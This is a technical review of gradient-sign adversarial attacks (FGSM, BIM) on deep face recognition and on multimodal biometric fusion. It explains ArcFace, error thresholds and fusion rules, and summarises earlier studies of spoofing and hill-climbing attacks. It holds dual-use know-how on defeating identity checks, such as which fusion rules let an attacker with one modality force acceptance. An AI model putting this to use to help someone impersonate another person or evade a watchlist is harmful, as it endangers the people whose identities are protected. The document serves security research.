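# Gradient-sign attacks on face recognition and multimodal biometric systems

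## How face recognition and biometric fusion work

Biometric recognition is the automatic recognition of people by physical or behavioural traits, such as face, iris, fingerprint, palmprint, voice or gait. Each of these traits is called a modality. Biometric recognition is used to unlock phones and open border gates. India's national identity programme, Aadhaar, had enrolled more than 1.3 billion people when Jain, Deb and Engelsma wrote *Biometrics* (2021). It is a multimodal system because it combines several modalities, comparing ten fingerprints, the face and both irises to catch anyone who enrols twice. A phone usually uses only a face or a fingerprint.

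Modern face recognition uses deep neural networks, which are known to be vulnerable to small changes in the input image. An attacker who can compute how a network's output responds to each pixel can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error, while the image still looks the same to a person. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step, and a family of other gradient-sign attacks builds on it. Whether such an attack gets someone past a recognition system also depends on how the image reaches the network, how the system processes the network's output, where the threshold is set, and whether the system also uses a second modality.

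### From photograph to decision

Every face recognition system starts with enrolment, in which a camera takes a picture of the person, software reduces it to a compact record called a template, and a database stores the template. When the person returns, a camera takes a new picture, called the probe, and the system compares it with the template. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) gives this outline for the whole field. The outline has changed less than the methods used for each step.

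First, a neural network called a detector draws a box around the face in the picture and marks five landmarks on the eyes, nose and mouth. Older datasets relied on a detector called MTCNN, and RetinaFace has since become a popular choice. Software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting the picture until the landmarks sit at standard positions, and cuts out a square of 112 × 112 pixels. According to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026), alignment alone raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an early deep face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

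The recognition network, typically a deep convolutional network of the ResNet type with tens of millions of parameters, takes the aligned square image and outputs an embedding, a vector of (usually) 512 numbers. The system scales the embedding to length one, so only its direction matters, and compares it with the stored template by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine reaches a fixed threshold, the system declares a match.

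*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critical study of facial recognition, describes how a system reduces about 2 million pixel values in a surveillance scene to 12,544 pixels in the aligned crop, then to 512 numbers in the embedding, and finally to one score. The compression from crop to embedding is about 25 to 1 counting pixels, or 74 to 1 counting three colour values per pixel. The paper gives roughly 4,000 to 1 for this step, but that is the ratio from the whole scene to the embedding. An attacker can slightly change all 37,632 colour values in the crop and needs to shift only the one score.

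People can't interpret the 512 numbers directly. Kim and colleagues describe embeddings as discriminative but opaque, since scars, age and expression all affect them and no single coordinate stands for any of these traits. Each network also has its own coordinates. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared embeddings of the same people from different models and got results no better than chance, with an average AUC of about 0.50. (AUC is the probability that a random pair of pictures of one person scores higher than a random pair of pictures of two different people.) Fitting a simple mapping from one network's space to the other's raised the average to between 0.955 and 0.987, depending on the dataset. So the networks had arranged people in much the same way, but along different axes. This makes it plausible that an attack computed on one face network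 would work on another, though the experiment didn't test any attacks.

### The ArcFace loss

A face network has to handle people who were not in its training data, so it can't be an ordinary classifier with one output for each known person. The standard method is to train such a classifier and then remove its last layer, leaving only the part that produces embeddings. During training, the last layer holds one weight vector for each identity, which acts as a kind of centre for that person's pictures.

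The trouble with the usual classification loss, softmax, is that it is too easily satisfied. It falls close to zero as soon as each picture is clearly nearer to its own centre than to the others, and it does little to pull one person's pictures into a tight bunch. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, fixed this with a handicap. For one training picture of person *y*, their loss comes to

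$$L=-\log\frac{A}{A+B},\qquad A=e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)},\qquad B=\sum_{k\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_k}$$

and training works to bring down the average of *L* over a batch of pictures. Here *A* is the weight of the right answer and *B* the combined weight of the wrong ones, with *k* running over every other identity in the training set. The angle *θ<sub>k</sub>* lies between the picture's embedding and the centre of identity *k*, and *θ<sub>y</sub>* is the angle to the picture's own centre, with all vectors at length one. The scale *s*, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, stretches the cosines, since values between −1 and 1 are too close together for the fraction to get anywhere near one when there are thousands of identities. The margin *m* is 0.5 radians, or about 28.6 degrees. The fraction is the probability that the classifier assigns to the right person, and the loss shrinks as that probability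 grows.

During training, the margin adds 28.6 degrees to the angle between each picture and its own centre. For a picture 30 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from a single rival, the exponents without the margin are 64 × cos 30° = 55.4 and 64 × cos 60° = 32. The loss is then practically zero, and training has nothing left to improve. With the margin, the first exponent falls to 64 × cos 58.6° = 33.3, only slightly above the second, and the loss is about 0.24. Training therefore keeps pulling the picture towards its centre and away from the rival.

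Deng and colleagues measured the margin's effect on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set of people who were not in the network's training data. With the margin, pictures lay on average 28.05 degrees from the centre of their own person's embeddings, compared with 33.97 degrees for the same loss without it. The distance from one person's centre to the nearest other person's centre hardly changed (66.55 degrees with the margin, 65.60 without), so on new faces the gain came mostly from tighter clusters. On a harder test that pairs frontal with profile views, the margin raised accuracy from 89.79% to 95.56%. A larger model with more training data reached 99.83% on LFW. Margin losses of this kind still lead the field, according to Kim and colleagues, and the later ones are mostly variations on the same idea. AdaFace, for instance, adjusts the margin to the quality of the picture.

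The ArcFace loss depends only on the angles of the training pictures, so its margin does not guarantee that an attacker must push a face 28.6 degrees to cause an error. The formula does not include how far the embedding moves when the pixels change a little. Two networks could place every training picture at the same angles, and so have the same loss, even if the embedding changed gradually between those pictures in one network and abruptly in the other. To a first approximation, the change in the cosine score is the sum, over all 37,632 colour values, of each value's slope times its change. Small slopes can add up to a large change in the score if every colour change has the right sign, and no term of the ArcFace loss limits that sum. This doesn't prove that ArcFace models are fragile, but their accuracy on clean pictures is no evidence that they are robust, so one has to attack them to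 find out.

### Thresholds and errors

Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they claim to be. Identification searches for one face among many. Sometimes the searcher knows that the person is in the database and only wants a ranked list. In a watchlist search, the person is often not in the database, so the system again needs a threshold to decide whether any match is close enough. Identification errors increase with the size of the database, since every extra entry is another chance of a false alarm. The best systems still perform very well. Kim and colleagues report a search in tests by NIST, the US standards institute, that missed 0.13% of people against a gallery of 12.4 million.

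Verification has two error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons, those between different people, that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, so neither figure means much without the other. NIST adds that the two people in each impostor comparison should be similar in age, sex and ethnicity. Otherwise, too many of the comparisons are easy to reject, and the FMR looks better than it is.

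Researchers often summarize a system's accuracy with the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal. The EER is useful for ranking systems but a poor guide to how one will perform in use, because few operators would run a system such as a bank login at that threshold. They instead set the threshold to give a chosen FMR and accept the resulting FNMR. The large ArcFace model scored 99.83% on LFW, but it rejected 4.4% of genuine pairs on IJB-C, a benchmark of difficult stills and video frames, when Deng and colleagues set the threshold to accept one in 10,000 impostor comparisons.

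Thresholds also transfer poorly between populations. In *Flexibility Has a Price* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of logins that use several modalities, a face threshold set to give an FMR of 1% on one group of people gave 1.68% on another. Reports of an attack's success therefore need to state the threshold and the population used to set it.

### One gate, four ways to combine

*A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (Singh, Singh and Ross, 2019) lists five stages at which a designer can combine two sources, such as a face camera and an iris camera at a gate. One stage, merging ranked lists, makes sense only for identification, so a gate that does verification can use the other four.

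Input-level fusion, which Singh and colleagues call sensor-level fusion, combines the raw images before any network processes them. For example, the designer might scale the face and iris images to the same size and stack them like the colour channels of a single image. One network then produces a single embedding for the pair. This kind of fusion is more common with several images of the same trait, such as a frontal and a profile view joined into a mosaic. The pixels of a face image do not naturally correspond to those of an iris image, but a network can still be trained on the stack.

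Feature-level fusion uses a separate network for each camera. The face network outputs a vector of 512 numbers, and the iris network outputs its own vector. The system then joins the two vectors end to end or feeds them into further layers that learn a shared representation. It still makes only one comparison and uses one threshold.

In score-level fusion, the system compares the face and the iris with their stored templates separately, then combines the two scores. Suppose the face scores 0.70, the iris scores 0.40, and the threshold is 0.50. The system accepts the person if it uses the mean (0.55) or the maximum (0.70), but rejects them if it uses the minimum (0.40). According to Singh and colleagues, score-level fusion is the most common type in the literature, because commercial matchers usually output only scores.

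Decision-level fusion combines the separate accept-or-reject decisions for each modality. With a threshold of 0.50 for each, our visitor's face passes and his iris fails. Majority voting is a popular rule, but two votes can tie, so the gate's designer must choose whether to require both modalities to pass, which rejects the visitor, or only one, which admits him.

Feature-level and score-level fusion are sometimes mathematically equivalent. In their main design for three modalities, Wang and colleagues used feature-level fusion, scaling each embedding to length one and joining the embeddings end to end with equal weight. The cosine between two such joined vectors is the average of the separate cosines, so the method is equivalent to the sum rule for scores, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The two kinds of fusion differ only when the weights are unequal or further layers mix the vectors.

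Raw scores from two networks can be on different scales, so many systems normalise them before averaging. In the same study, the threshold for an FMR of 1% was a cosine of 0.234 for the face and 0.979 for the iris. An iris score of 0.95 was therefore rejected, while a face score of 0.30 matched by a comfortable margin.

### What fusion gains

The usual argument for fusion is that it improves accuracy. Two independent traits should carry more information about a person than one, and a second modality can help the system recognize a genuine user whose face is badly lit. The size of the benefit depends on the second modality, and Wang and colleagues recently measured it.

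The MULB+ dataset combines hand and visible-light iris images from an existing collection, MULB, with faces from LFW, so that each person in MULB is assigned an LFW face. A publicly available ResNet-100 trained with ArcFace processed the faces. The test covered 109 of these composite people, with 327 genuine trials and 6,804 impostor trials. The FNMR column uses thresholds chosen using data from people outside the test to give an FMR of 1%.

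| Modalities | EER | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| Hand | 1.53% | 1.53% |
| Iris | 8.64% | 21.10% |
| Face and hand | 0.61% | 0.31% |
| Face and iris | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| Iris and hand | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| All three | 0.51% | 0.31% |

Adding hand data improved on face recognition alone, but adding iris data did not. The improvement calls for caution because it rests on very few attempts. With 327 genuine trials, 0.92% is three rejections and 0.61% is two, so the EER advantage of face and hand over face alone is about one attempt. In the stricter comparison in the last column, it is two. Another reason for caution is that each composite person's face and hand came from different people, so the data could not show any tendency for one person's modalities to fail together.

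The study gives firmer evidence that the accuracy of fusion depends heavily on its components. When Wang and colleagues replaced their iris method, a general-purpose image network, with a specialised one that performed worse on these pictures, the EER for iris rose to 18.71%. Combining face and iris then gave an EER of 10.70%, more than ten times that of face alone. A second modality can make recognition much less accurate if the fusion rule gives it as much weight as the first. The EER of the best pair, iris and hand, rose from 0.31% to 2.45% when each modality had three enrolment images instead of ten. On their other dataset, videos of 43 speakers, face recognition alone made no errors, so adding voice could not improve accuracy.

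Many systems let users present whichever modalities they can at the time, which helps someone with a bandaged hand but also gives an impostor several combinations to try. The same paper measures this risk on MULB+. The weakest single combination accepted 1.21% of impostor trials. When a match on any of the seven combinations was enough, 301 of the 6,804 impostor trials (4.42%) were accepted.

Those impostors made no effort to fool the system. Each trial compared one person's genuine samples with another person's account, as did the impostor trials behind every FMR and EER in the table. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude false samples shown to the sensor and inputs adapted to the system's responses, so these error rates don't cover an attacker who computes the pixels of an input image.

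### The attacker

An attacker may attempt dodging or impersonation. In a dodging attack, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, he tries to avoid being recognised, perhaps because his face is on a watchlist. He needs the cosine between his picture and his own template to fall below the threshold, which produces a false non-match. Any direction away from that template will do. In an impersonation attack, he tries to pass as a particular other person, so he has to raise the cosine with that person's template above the threshold, which produces a false match. Impersonation is generally harder because the picture has to match one specific template. The success rate for one kind of attack is a poor guide to the success rate for the other.

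Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the score. A black-box attacker lacks those weights and typically builds the attack on another network, hoping it will also work on the target. Kilany and Mahfouz also describe a middle case, in which the attacker needs access to the target network only while training a generator of adversarial images.

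They doubt that the white-box case is common in practice, because designers usually keep their parameters private. That may well be true of large vendors, but Deng and colleagues released their trained models along with their code, and Wang and colleagues built an entire authentication system from networks that anyone can download. If a small firm builds its system the same way, an attacker can download much of what a white-box attack requires. White-box results therefore seem realistic for systems built on public models and a worst case for the rest.

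The attacker's access to the system matters at least as much. In the simplest experiments, the researcher alters a stored picture, often the aligned crop itself, and feeds it directly to the network, so every pixel arrives exactly as computed. In an injection attack on a real system, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds in a false digital picture, for example through a tampered app. The pixels also arrive intact unless the system then detects, rotates and rescales the face, which blends neighbouring pixels and may weaken a finely tuned pattern. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a print, a screen, a mask or a pair of patterned glasses. The pattern must then survive printing, lighting, distance and angle, and changes too small for the eye to notice are the most likely to be lost.

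An attack on a multimodal system also depends on how many modalities the attacker can manipulate, which is often only one. Suppose an impostor at the two-camera gate can inject a false face picture but has to show his own iris, which scores 0.10 against the victim's template. If the gate averages the two scores and opens at 0.50, he needs a face score of 0.90, which is difficult but conceivable for someone who can compute gradients. If the gate requires both modalities to pass, his iris score keeps him out however good the face is. If one modality is enough, a face score of 0.50 lets him in regardless of his iris score.

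## Fusion and spoofing before gradient attacks, to 2013

The belief that fusion protects a biometric system from forgers is older than gradient attacks on face networks. It rests on two arguments. The first is that a forger who uses a photograph or a fake fingertip has to copy every trait the system checks, and two traits are harder to copy than one. The second is that errors in different traits are nearly independent. A man who happens to look like somebody else is no more likely to share that person's iris pattern, so the probability that both traits falsely match is roughly the product of the two separate false match rates.

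Kakade and Raut (2026), in *Biometric authentication systems*, still list multimodal systems as resistant to spoofing and unimodal ones as vulnerable to it. Their review covers literature from 2015 to 2025, so it leaves out the studies from 2009 to 2013 that tested this claim. Akhtar (2012), in the doctoral thesis *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, found that the claim was based only on intuition and the better accuracy of multimodal systems, with no theoretical or experimental support.

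A multimodal system's accuracy is a poor reason to expect it to be secure. Multiplying the error rates for two traits is right for an ordinary impostor, who has to match both by chance. A forger with a good copy of one trait has to match only the other by chance, or may not need to match it at all, depending on the fusion rule.

### One controlled modality under fixed rules

Suppose a gate checks face and iris, each with an FMR of 0.1%. The FNMR is 1% for the face and 2% for the iris, and errors are independent. If both modalities must pass (AND), an ordinary impostor gets in once in a million attempts, and the gate rejects 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98% of genuine users. If one pass is enough (OR), about 0.2% of ordinary impostors get in, and the gate rejects 0.02% of genuine users.

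Suppose that an attacker can make the face comparison pass or fail at will but does not affect the iris comparison. Under AND, an impersonator still needs a false match on the iris, which happens 0.1% of the time. That is a thousand times the rate for ordinary impostors, but a gate that used only the face would admit him every time, so fusion does protect against impersonation under this rule. Under OR, he always gets in. OR is better against dodging, because a person who makes his own face fail is rejected only when his iris fails too, which is 2% of the time, whereas under AND he is always rejected.

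A third modality makes majority voting possible. In the last row of the table, the system adds a fingerprint matcher with an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 1%, and accepts a user if any two of the three modalities match.

| Rule | Impostor accepted, no attack | Genuine user rejected, no attack | Impersonator accepted, face controlled | Dodger rejected, face controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.0001% | 2.98% | 0.1% | 100% |
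| OR | 0.2% | 0.02% | 100% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.0003% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 2.98% |

With two-of-three voting across face, iris and fingerprint, fooling the face matcher gives an attacker only one of the two votes he needs. An impersonator also needs a false match on the iris or the fingerprint, and a dodger needs a false non-match on one of them.

The same reasoning works for any number of modalities. If a system has *n* modalities and requires *k* of them to pass, an attacker who controls *c* of them can force an acceptance when *c* ≥ *k* and a rejection when *c* > *n* − *k*. Preventing both takes at least 2*c* + 1 modalities. An attacker who controls one of two modalities can therefore force one outcome or the other, whatever *k* the designer chooses, while a system with three modalities can prevent both.

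Averaging the scores instead raises the face score that an impersonator needs. If his own iris scores 0.05 and the threshold is 0.35, he needs a face score of 0.65, compared with 0.35 for the face alone. He still doesn't need a near-perfect copy. A dodger whose own iris scores 0.60 has to push his face score below 0.10.

Unequal weights change these figures. If the face has weight *w*, the iris score is *i* and the threshold is *t*, the impersonator needs a face score *f* with

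$$f\ge\frac{t-(1-w)\,i}{w}$$

If the face has a weight of 0.7, the attacker needs a face score of 0.48. If its weight is 0.3, he needs 1.05, which is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1. But the iris then has a weight of 0.7, so an attacker who can control the iris instead needs a score of only 0.48 there. Adding modalities with equal weights is a more general remedy, at least in theory. If every clean modality scores 0.05, the attacker needs a face score of 0.95 in a system with three modalities and an impossible 1.25 in a system with four. These calculations do not carry over directly to fusion layers learned from data, which follow no such simple formula.

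The median is a more robust way to combine three scores. It reaches the threshold exactly when at least two of the scores do, so with a common threshold it is equivalent to two-of-three voting. Wild, Radu and colleagues later built on this property in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (2016) by averaging only the scores close to the median, because a single spoofed sample can badly distort a sum.

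### Faking one trait

The arithmetic assumes that the attacker completely controls one modality, but a forger using latex may have much less control. In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (2009), Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju simulated a perfect fake of one modality by giving it the scores that genuine users get. False matches rose steeply under two standard fusion rules.

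Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, argued against the usual claim that a multimodal system is harder to spoof. Such a system gives an intruder more points to attack, and he may need to break only some of them. In their system of face and fingerprint, the false match rate rose dramatically when a forger faked either one. Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010), in *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters*, extended the question to face, iris and fingerprint, with some traits faked but not all. They also suggested setting the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected, which lets in fewer forgers but turns away more genuine users.

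Most of these results depended on the strong assumption that the fake was perfect. Akhtar points out that the 2010 study of face and fingerprint also tested some physical fake fingerprints, whose scores differed clearly from those of genuine fingerprints.

In 2011, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, relaxed the assumption. They placed the average score of a fake somewhere between those of impostors and genuine users:

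$$\mu_F=\alpha\,\mu_G+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_I$$

Here *μ<sub>G</sub>* and *μ<sub>I</sub>* are the average genuine and impostor scores, and *α* is the strength of the fake. When *α* is 0, the fake is no better than the forger's own finger, and when it is 1, the fake is a perfect copy. The spread of the scores follows the same formula.

The fusion rule in this experiment was the likelihood ratio. For each modality, the system estimates how common a given score is among genuine users and among impostors, and divides the first by the second. It then multiplies the ratios, assuming that the modalities are independent. When the system knows the score distributions exactly, no other rule has a lower FNMR at a given FMR. This holds only for impostors whose scores follow the distribution the system has learned, and a forger's scores do not. Suppose a fake fingerprint gets a score 1,000 times as common among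 genuine users as among impostors, and the forger's own face gets a score 100 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. The product of the two ratios is 10, which still favours the forger's claim to be genuine.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the model to scores from 517 people, using two face matchers and two fingers in four combinations. They set the threshold to accept 1% of ordinary impostors. In one system, a fake fingerprint with a strength just above 0.15 raised the impostor acceptance rate to more than 50%. Fake faces had a smaller effect, though a strong enough one pushed the rate above 10% in every system. The forger thus gains most by faking the more accurate modality, here the fingerprint. The face matchers separated people less well, so a good face score counted for less and the unfaked fingerprint led to more rejections.

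### Real fakes, of one trait and of both

The strength of 0.15 was a parameter in a model. Akhtar then tested actual fakes, with fingerprints cast in latex, silicone, gelatin and alginate from moulds that the fingers' owners helped make. The fake faces were photographs of the target shown to the camera on a laptop. No public collection had fakes of both traits from the same people, so Akhtar paired faces and fingerprints at random and averaged the results over 25 runs. The fingerprint matcher compared the fine details of the ridges, and the face matcher used a method from before deep networks that compared features around landmarks such as the eyes and nose.

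The table gives the results for latex fingerprints and laptop photographs, with thresholds set to accept 1% of ordinary impostors. The weights in the weighted sum come from training data. The extended likelihood ratio, one of the rules the 2009 study proposed as a defence, counts successful spoofs as part of the impostor distribution.

| Fusion rule | Genuine users rejected | Fake face accepted | Fake fingerprint accepted | Both fakes accepted |
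|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17.41% | 15.58% | 28.38% | 46.00% |
| Product | 5.15% | 1.93% | 63.22% | 66.57% |
| Weighted sum | 5.05% | 2.17% | 64.91% | 67.83% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.46% | 1.22% | 64.94% | 66.38% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 5.63% | 1.17% | 64.68% | 66.03% |

A forger with only a latex fingerprint got past four of the five fusion rules nearly two thirds of the time. Copying the second trait as well added only a few percentage points, so the argument that multimodal systems take more effort to spoof fails here. The extended likelihood ratio did no better than the ordinary one. Its designers had to guess how often forgers would attack and how often they would succeed, and they assumed perfect fakes.

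The product, the weighted sum and the likelihood ratio were similarly robust. Akhtar describes all the standard rules this way, but the plain sum differed from the others. It accepted fewer than half as many latex fingerprints as the other rules, but about eight times as many fake faces as the weighted sum or the product. It also rejected 17% of genuine users.

The figures for fake faces are low because the face matcher was so weak that the other rules relied mostly on the fingerprint. The laptop photographs were excellent fakes, scoring very close to genuine faces. With a face matcher as accurate as ArcFace, the trained rules would give the face much more weight, and a convincing fake face could presumably be as effective as latex was here.

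The acceptance rate for fake fingerprints depended heavily on the material. In a second pairing, with silicone fingerprints and personal photographs like those a forger might find on a social network, the likelihood ratio accepted 21.32% of the fake fingerprints, while the perfect-fake assumption predicted 96.82%. For latex, the assumption predicted 95.22%, compared with the measured 64.94% in the table. The early simulations therefore exaggerated the danger from fake fingerprints, by a factor of more than four for silicone, but their conclusion that one fake can be enough to fool a multimodal system was correct.

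Akhtar, Biggio and colleagues (2011) faked both face and fingerprint in *Robustness of multi-modal biometric systems under realistic spoof attacks against all traits*, and found that the false match rate could rise remarkably even with imperfect copies. The thesis reports results for silicone fingerprints and laptop photographs under the likelihood ratio, with a threshold strict enough to reject every ordinary impostor in the training data. At that threshold, the system accepted 0.31% of ordinary impostors in the test data and 55.01% of forgers with both fakes.

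Even so, Akhtar found that forgers with both fakes had less success against the fused system than forgers with one fake had against a system using that trait alone. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) modelled fakes of varying quality under sum, product and Bayes rules, and found that combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single ones.

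### Attacks behind the sensor

Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2013), in *Multimodal Biometric Fusion*, studied an indirect attack, in which the attacker bypasses the camera or fingerprint reader that a forger would have to fool and submits invented templates straight to the matcher. The attacker sees the fused similarity score after each attempt and uses it to guide the next, a method known as hill climbing.

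The attack targets a face-and-iris system whose templates store the face as real numbers and the iris as bits. It starts from a random template and adjusts the face numbers to raise the score while holding the iris bits fixed. When that search stops, it holds the face numbers fixed and improves the iris bits with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates. It alternates between the two searches until the score reaches the threshold or the attempts run out.

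Gomez-Barrero and colleagues attacked 170 accounts under four fusion rules, with thresholds set for an FMR of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%. The attack succeeded against every account under each combination of rule and threshold. Based on the study's efficiency figures, the rules differed only in the average number of comparisons the attack needed.

| Fusion rule | EER | Comparisons at FMR 0.1% | Comparisons at FMR 0.01% |
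|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.83% | 5,200 | 7,300 |
| Product | 0.91% | 5,200 | 7,300 |
| Maximum | 1.17% | 7,600 | 9,800 |
| Minimum | 5.41% | 4,300 | 5,700 |

The attack defeated the minimum rule (the score-level version of AND) fastest and the maximum rule (the version of OR) slowest. AND protects against an impersonator only while one modality stays clean, and here the attacker controlled both, so the result does not contradict the earlier arithmetic. The search method also explains part of the difference. Under the minimum rule, the genetic algorithm soon stopped making progress, and the attack switched back to the face search, which needs far fewer comparisons.

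Gomez-Barrero and colleagues recommend the maximum rule where resistance to this kind of attack matters more than accuracy. That seems a bad trade, because the rule forces the attacker to make about 46% more comparisons at an FMR of 0.1% but accepts anyone who can produce a high enough score in one modality.

In this experiment, attacking the face alone seldom succeeded, even under the maximum rule. The first face search opened 5 of the 170 accounts at an FMR of 0.1% and none at 0.01%. Either the search stopped too early or the scale of the face scores, even after normalisation, was too low for them to reach the threshold often. An OR rule on separate decisions avoids this scale problem, so the low success rate doesn't show that the maximum rule is safe against an attack on one modality.

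The attack also requires thousands of comparisons against one account, with the system returning a numerical score for each. Limiting failed attempts or returning only an accept-or-reject answer would stop this version of it. A white-box attacker does not need this trial and error.

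## The gradient-sign method and its adaptation to face embeddings, 2014 to 2018

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest tool for a white-box attacker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Face verification has no such list, so an attacker has to choose a different quantity to increase, but the rest of the method stays the same.

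### The best step under a per-pixel limit

A computer stores a colour image as a list of *n* numbers. The attacker wants to change them so that the network's loss *L* rises as much as possible while the picture still looks the same to a person. To approximate "looks the same", researchers usually cap the change to each number at a perturbation budget, *ε*. If black is 0 and white is 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

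Finding the best change exactly is impractical for a large network, because the loss is such a complicated function of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with its linear approximation around the original image *x*:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the change to colour value *i*, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the slope of the loss with respect to that value. The list of all the slopes is the gradient. Training software already computes slopes for the network's weights by backpropagation, and the same procedure gives the slopes for the colour values in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

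The approximate problem is easy, because each colour value has its own limit and its own term in the sum. The most that *g<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub>* can contribute is *ε* times the absolute value of *g<sub>i</sub>*. The attacker gets that by moving the value up by the full *ε* if its slope is positive and down by the full *ε* if it is negative. The best step is therefore

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i|=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1$$

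The sum of absolute slopes is the L1 norm of the gradient. If an image has only three values, with slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and the budget is 0.03, the attacker changes the values by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03, which raises the loss by about 0.03 × 0.71 = 0.021. The third value moves as far as the first, though its slope is 50 times smaller, because the budget applies to each value separately. Moving the third value less would not let the others move further.

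If the limit is instead on the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), changing one pixel more leaves less change for the others, so the best step follows the gradient itself rather than its sign. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the general rule that, to a first approximation, the best step raises the loss by *ε* times the gradient's dual norm, which is the L1 norm for a per-pixel limit and the ordinary length for a limit on overall length.

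So far the attacker only wants the network to be wrong. To get a particular wrong answer, he uses it as the label in the loss and subtracts the step, which makes the network more likely to give that answer.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such errors arise because deep networks are too linear, while the popular explanations at the time blamed their extreme nonlinearity. A linear classifier computes its score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. With *n* inputs and an average absolute weight of *m*, a sign step of size *ε* raises the score by *εmn*. The limit on each pixel's change stays the same as the image gets larger, but *n* grows, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score.

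Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the loss mostly cancel out. With *n* slopes of equal size, a change with random signs typically moves the loss by only 1/√*n* as much as the sign step does. The aligned face crop described earlier has 37,632 colour values, so the sign step is about 194 times as effective as noise that changes every value by the same amount. Good results on ordinary noisy pictures are therefore weak evidence that a system can resist attacks.

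For logistic regression, a linear model that separates two classes, the sign step is exactly the worst change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with *ε* = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This budget is large, but people can still read the digits. They also shifted the colour values of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and this changed the class that GoogLeNet, a deep network, assigned to it.

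In the formula *εmn*, the typical weight *m* is usually smaller in networks with more inputs, so vulnerability grows more slowly than the number of inputs *n*. Designers set the initial weights so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer, which makes a typical weight shrink like 1/√*n*. The total effect then grows like *n*/√*n* = √*n*. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples *n*, so the effect of a fixed budget should roughly double. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this square-root law for a wide class of networks before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, though strong regularisation (a penalty that holds the slopes down) weakened and eventually removed it.

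*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions, and the slopes are constant inside each region and change at its borders. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. In the experiment, the path between them crossed many regions, and FGSM directions tended to cross more regions than random directions did.

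That refutes the literal claim, but the linear estimate can still be useful. Slopes can change at every border by too little to make the sum inaccurate, and the linear term dominated in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Whether it still dominates depends on the budget, and an attacker concerned about this can take smaller steps.

### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM with a small step size *α* and recomputes the gradient each time:

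$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big),\qquad x_0=x$$

The attacker starts with the original image, computes the gradient, and moves every colour value by *α* in the direction of the gradient's sign. Clipping then pulls any value more than *ε* from the original back to that limit, and any value below black or above white back into range. With *ε* = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that began at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the altered image and repeats the process.

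Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale, and set the number of steps to the smaller of *ε* + 4 and 1.25*ε*, which is 10 for a budget of 8. A value that always moves in the same direction needs only eight steps to use the full budget, and the extra two allow for some changes of direction. The attack takes about ten times as much computation as FGSM, but that is still very little for a single picture.

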